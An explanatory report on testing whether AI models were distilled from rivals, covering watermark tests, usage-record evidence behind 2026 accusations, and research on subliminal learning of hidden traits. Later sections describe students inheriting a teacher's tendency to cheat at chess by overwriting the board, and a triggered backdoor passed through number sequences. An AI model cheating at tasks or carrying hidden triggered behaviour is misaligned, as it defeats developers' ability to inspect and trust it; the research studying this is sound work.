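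Results can differ even between two sets of mathematics problems, which is why Rawat and colleagues' full test missed one known student of R1, the public model s1.1-32B. R1's lead was far above the threshold on s1, a set that s1.1-32B's makers assembled (p = 8.5 × 10⁻³⁴), but on OpenMathInstruct-2 it was 0.105, below the threshold of 0.176.

A negative result is weak evidence against distillation, even when the tester picks the right subject. With three-token windows and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the new test in *Watermark Basins* detected 45 percent of students. If half of all suspects were distilled models like those students, a positive result would raise the probability of distillation from 50 to 99.8 percent, while a negative result would lower it only to about 36 percent.

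### The evidence behind public accusations

When companies have publicly accused others of distilling their models, they have relied mainly on records of who used those models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
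|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Anthropic also cites matching IP addresses and, in some cases, reports from other companies that saw the same actors on their own platforms. It mentions "behavioral fingerprinting systems", but these look for patterns in the requests that reach Claude. In the statement, Anthropic reports no test of the accused companies' models. Rawat and colleagues likewise describe the industry's defences as dependent on usage records.

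Such records are good evidence that a company collected answers deliberately, which no test of a model can show. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Such reasoning is useful as training data, and it would be odd for an ordinary customer to request it in bulk. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours to capture its abilities. But the records don't show which of Claude's answers the companies kept, or which released models were trained on them. Outsiders also can't check the attributions without the underlying data.

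Usage records can also reveal kinds of distillation that leave no watermark. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against rubrics to guide reinforcement learning. A student trained this way learns from scores, so it doesn't pick up a bias from Claude's choice of words unless its developer also trained it on Claude's text.

OpenAI made a similar case that month, telling a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' output, according to Just Security. In June, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a further accusation against operators linked to Alibaba.

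Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, has a chapter on distillation. WDEZ reports that the company said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs, with the largest again linked to Alibaba. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts that campaign at 151 million exchanges. It also says that some labs silently sent their own customers' requests to Claude and some bought transcripts from resellers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, says such purchases are harder to stop than direct collection. They are also harder to prove from account records, because the account belongs to the reseller or its customers.

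American officials have made stronger claims about particular models. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable," according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). His claim concerns what went into a finished model, which account records alone can't establish. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declined to confirm it at the time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September.

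Also in July, The Standard's *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business* reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that the US was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. If Bessent meant keyed statistical watermarks, this would be evidence from the models' behaviour, and much stronger than resemblance. He could have meant that, since Google had been watermarking Gemini's text, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had yet announced a text watermark. He may have been using the word loosely for familiar phrases or for models that call themselves by another model's name. The forum post *How To Catch a Distilled Model* opens with a joke about a new national AI that introduces itself as "Claude from Anthropic". Such an introduction suggests that Claude's words were in the training data, but an ordinary web crawl could have supplied them because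 so many people post chatbot conversations online.

In an advisory on 8 September, US agencies formally accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce has said that the American accusations lack a factual basis and that many US companies have distilled Chinese models.

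Account records and model tests would be much more convincing together. An owner who has identified a group of accounts also has every answer those accounts received, and can use those answers to run a supervised test. Kimi K3's weights are public, so anyone can test it with open-model access. With supervised, open-model access, Sander and colleagues could easily detect marked text when it made up only 1 percent of the training data. If a separate key had marked only the suspicious accounts' answers, a positive result would link those accounts to a particular finished model.

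A watermark test isn't possible for the campaigns Anthropic described in February and June, because Claude's text carried no announced watermark until August. A test of Kimi K3, which came out in July, would have to rely on unintended patterns in Claude's text. Anthropic's current watermark would only partly help with later models, because it can't show which account collected the text.

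## What inherited traces show about the transfer of hidden traits

A trace in a student is evidence about its past training. It may also be a warning about its behaviour, according to an argument with three steps:

1. Text sampled from a model carries a signature specific to that model.
2. A student trained on the text absorbs the signature.
3. What the student absorbs can include dispositions, such as a preference or a readiness to cheat, that no reader would find in the text.

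Watermarks and fingerprints are good evidence for the first two steps, but they don't establish the last one. When a student learns to write "clear" too often after "were", the same excess can be found by counting words in the training text, and copying it lowers the student's cross-entropy loss. A love of owls isn't present in a list of numbers in this way. To acquire one from such a list, a student would have to change its answers to questions that look nothing like its training text. Most of the evidence that this happens comes from experiments on *subliminal learning*.

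### Preferences learned from numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in 2026. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A system prompt such as "You love owls" gives the teacher a preference.
2. The teacher continues short sequences of numbers, and the researchers discard any reply that contains anything else.
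3. The researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining sequences. It starts from the same base model as the teacher and never sees the system prompt.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, in many different phrasings, and compare its answers with those of the untrained model.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that Cloud and colleagues also found transfer through code and mathematical reasoning, and that the traits included misaligned behaviour as well as preferences. Two of Cloud and colleagues' controls narrow down the cause. A Qwen student did not pick up the preference from GPT-4.1's numbers. And when they shuffled the numbers across all the responses, which keeps the numbers but destroys their order, transfer in GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply.

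The effect is less dependable in open models. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen2.5-7B they found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer from a system prompt in one of four models, and no meaningful transfer of a more complex bias, the statement "AI is superior to humans".

The transfer of a hidden trait depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 25,800 sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. A fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3 percent of the time, while a student with a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, did so 87 percent of the time. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had found that transfer rose and then fell as the rank increased,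 and disappeared under full fine-tuning. The paper concluded that LoRA itself produced the effect. Feng and colleagues dispute this. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference best, and with 500,000 sequences full fine-tuning transferred it strongly too.

That answers the claim that LoRA is necessary, but the high percentages depend partly on how Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate. They used the rate that gave the strongest transfer. When they instead used the rate at which students best predicted new number sequences, as a developer might, students of the owl and dog teachers showed little preference for their teacher's animal at any rank, though students of the cat and dolphin teachers still preferred theirs.

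Nief and colleagues also found that a preference can depend on the context in which the student learned it. They trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers to questions about favourite animals under that prompt, but in 0.9 percent under Qwen's default prompt.

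### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initial weights in a direction aligned with the teacher. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive a related result.

Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher's training then changes its weights by a small amount d. For some unrelated input, let J be the table of sensitivities that gives the change in each output per unit change in each weight. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student trains to close that gap, with squared error as its loss, its first step is

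s = η JᵀJ d

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

s · d = η |Jd|²

which is a square and can't be negative. The student therefore never steps away from the teacher's change, whatever the input was about. If d was itself a small step that made the teacher love owls more, the student's step makes it love owls more too, or at worst leaves it as it was.

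In a model with two weights, the teacher's training might change them by (2, 1). An output with sensitivities (1, −1) to those weights then rises by 2 − 1 = 1. To match that rise, a student built on the same base model moves its weights in the direction (1, −1). Its second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the overlap with (2, 1) is still positive, at 1. In a student built on another base model, the same output might have sensitivities (−1, 1). That student would move in the direction (−1, 1), and the overlap would be −1.

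The result gives a direction but no size, and it holds only for small changes, whereas real training takes many steps on sampled tokens. Still, Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned the digits from labelled images. The student started with the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it became able to classify digits. Li and colleagues found that this works only if the teacher and student share their initial weights.

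The theorem does not explain why students learn watermarks. A green list or a SynthID tournament changes how software samples text from the teacher but does not change the teacher's weights, so d is zero. Any student can learn these watermarks from token frequencies, whatever its initial weights.

### What carries the preference

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism for the transfer of hidden traits between language models. A language model computes a long list of internal values at each token. A *steering vector* is a fixed list of amounts that researchers add to these values to change the model's behaviour in a particular way. Blank and colleagues found that a system prompt such as "You love cats" affects the teacher much like a single steering vector, and that training gives the student a similar vector.

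They tested this in both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference. When they reset a trained student's values along its own learned vector, more than half of its preference disappeared. The vector therefore explains much of the transfer, but not all of it.

This account suggests how a student trained on numbers can pick up its teacher's tendency to mention cats. The vector that makes the teacher mention cats also slightly shifts which numbers it picks. The filter removes the mentions of cats but leaves the shifted numbers. A student can reproduce those shifts by learning the vector, which also makes the student mention cats. In another model, the same concept shifts the numbers differently. When Blank and colleagues steered OLMo, an open model, with its own vectors, it became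 worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen wrote under the corresponding prompts.

The shifts are concentrated in a few tokens. Schrodi and colleagues traced them to *divergence tokens*, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. Training only on those positions preserved the transfer, and leaving them out weakened it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much a biased prompt changes the probability of each token in a teacher's text. Five tokens per sequence accounted for about 67 percent of the total change for an owl preference and 71 percent for malicious responses.

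In some small models, number frequencies alone can transfer much of a teacher's hidden preference. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often each number came first in 10,000 completions by a biased teacher. They then replaced every number in an unbiased model's completions with a random draw at those frequencies, which left no meaningful order or connection to the prompts. Students in the Pythia-160M family trained on this data acquired 40 to 92 percent of the preference that they acquired from the teacher's real sequences. In OLMo-1B models, the share was only 5 to 36 percent. The OLMo result fits better with Cloud and colleagues' shuffling control in GPT-4.1 nano, so the importance of number frequencies seems to vary with the model.

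### Watermarks and hidden traits compared

| | Watermarks | Subliminally learned traits |
|---|---|---|
| Must teacher and student share a base model? | No | Not strictly, but transfer through sampled text is usually much stronger if they do |
| Does the signal depend on particular tokens? | Yes, on the tokens that the key favours | Yes, often on a few positions per text, or on number frequencies |
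| Does paraphrase remove it? | Mostly, if an unmarked model does the rewriting | Not when the biased teacher writes the paraphrase |
| Does it change behaviour that matters? | Very little | Sometimes, with the strongest cases mostly from training on probabilities |

The base model makes the largest difference. Tests have found inherited watermarks in students with 24 different architectures. Tang and colleagues looked for hidden preferences under many training settings and counted the students that favoured the target animal more than every comparable control did.

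| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures, Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

All these results are statistically significant, so a shared base model isn't strictly necessary. But the effects between different models are small, and the strongest ones in Pythia often came after training had gone on long enough to damage the student's language. Larger models show a similar gap. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, while the Llama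 student named them in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training.

Hidden traits transfer more easily between model families through ordinary prose, but some of the trait may leak through the meaning of the text. In *phantom transfer*, a teacher with a hidden preference answers everyday instructions, and a filter is meant to remove any answer that hints at the preference. Feng and colleagues examined a published dataset of this kind from a teacher that favoured Catholicism. About one answer in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When they repeated the experiment with a different AI judge that rejected about half of such answers, students with rank-1 adapters named Catholicism about half as often. Part of the transfer therefore came from meaning that the first filter had missed.

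This matters for the distillation disputes because a company that distils a rival's model will usually start from its own base model, and hidden traits then pass weakly if at all. Even without any attack, a developer is most exposed to hidden traits when it trains a model on text from another version of the same model.

The two lines of research have tested paraphrasing differently. Moderate rewriting by another model hid TextSeal's watermark from most tests, although classifiers could still recognise the original author of most paraphrased chat answers. Gisler and colleagues instead used a teacher biased towards a particular animal to reword existing text without changing its meaning. Students trained on the result showed a preference for that animal up to 19 percentage points higher, even when the text expressed dislike of it. Keeping the content fixed therefore doesn't block the trait,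 but the experiment didn't test an unbiased rewriter. If a few token choices carry the trait, new wording should replace many of them.

### Beyond favourite animals

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested four traits more likely to worry a developer than a harmless preference for owls. In all four cases, teacher and student came from the same Qwen model. Some students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, and others on sampled text alone. Where there were several setups, the table shows the best student's result. A dash means the researchers reported no such student.

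| Trait | Before training | Trained on probabilities | Trained on sampled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to cheat at chess | 10.9% | 58.3% | – |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | 0% | 23.5% | 8.5%, after a peak of 17.0% |
| Counting letters correctly | 27.3% | – | 59.8% |
| Predicting the outputs of a small random network (share of variance explained) | Almost no valid answers | 0.38 | 0.00 |

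In the most striking result, researchers steered a teacher to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. Three students then trained on 100,000 of its number sequences and won 43 percent of their games. Students of unsteered teachers, or of teachers steered in random directions, tried to cheat in at most 7.3 percent of games, so training on numbers doesn't produce cheating by itself.

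But these students learned from probabilities, which can contain more information than the text. Tang and colleagues showed this with students trained on a bear-loving teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. The text never mentioned bears, but the teacher's lists sometimes did. Leaving animal names out of the loss cut the transfer drastically. Students trained only on sampled text are a better comparison with watermarks, but the evidence from them is thinner. The French habit, a *backdoor* because a trigger sets it off, needed 50 times as much data and stayed weaker. Nothing transferred from the random network's outputs except the format of the answers. Letter counting did transfer, while a control student trained on the untrained model's answers to the same instructions stayed at 26.6 percent. But Qwen could already count letters somewhat, and the same experiment failed when the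 student was Nemotron, a model from another family.

A student may also inherit something less specific than the teacher's disposition. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers that either loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers named cats 42 percent of the time and students of the cat-hating teachers 39 percent, compared with 8 percent for the original model. These students had apparently learned the topic but not the attitude. With owls, however, students of the owl-hating teacher never named owls as their favourite, while students of the owl-loving teacher did so 9 percent of the time. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that related traits often rise together, and that a student can gain more of a related trait than of the teacher's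 own.

### Two readings of the watermark evidence

The watermark experiments may show that text can carry a great deal that nobody sees. Sander and colleagues, for example, recovered hidden messages from students' answers. A developer who reads a dataset and finds nothing wrong with it has therefore learned little about its statistical patterns. Students can also inherit a teacher's signature and traits together. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a teacher with a visual preference supplied only numerical labels for an unrelated task, so its student had no prose to copy. Even after the researchers removed the animal names, the student's wording was closer to the teacher's in 168 examples, while a control student's was closer in 71 and the two tied in 95.

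For watermarks themselves, the better reading is that the student has only learned token frequencies in the ordinary way. The results give no evidence that it acquires a disposition along with the watermark.

But learning frequencies can have unexpected side effects. Tang and colleagues trained Pythia students on random numbers drawn at the teacher's frequencies, and the students developed a preference for one animal. The text contained no information beyond those frequencies. The preference came from the students' weights, which linked the numbers to the animal because the teacher had nearly the same weights.

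A watermark key picks its tokens at random, so there is no reason to expect its pattern to match any concept in the student. Blank and colleagues tested something similar by steering teachers with random vectors. The students learned those vectors too, but acquired no recognisable trait from them. Inherited watermarks are likewise measurable but have no meaning.

A watermark test can show that a student trained on a suspect teacher's text, which is a reason to look further if the two share a base model. But it can't show whether the student inherited a hidden trait. Detecting the trait requires testing the student's behaviour in more than one context, because Nief and colleagues' wolf-loving student looked normal when its system prompt changed.
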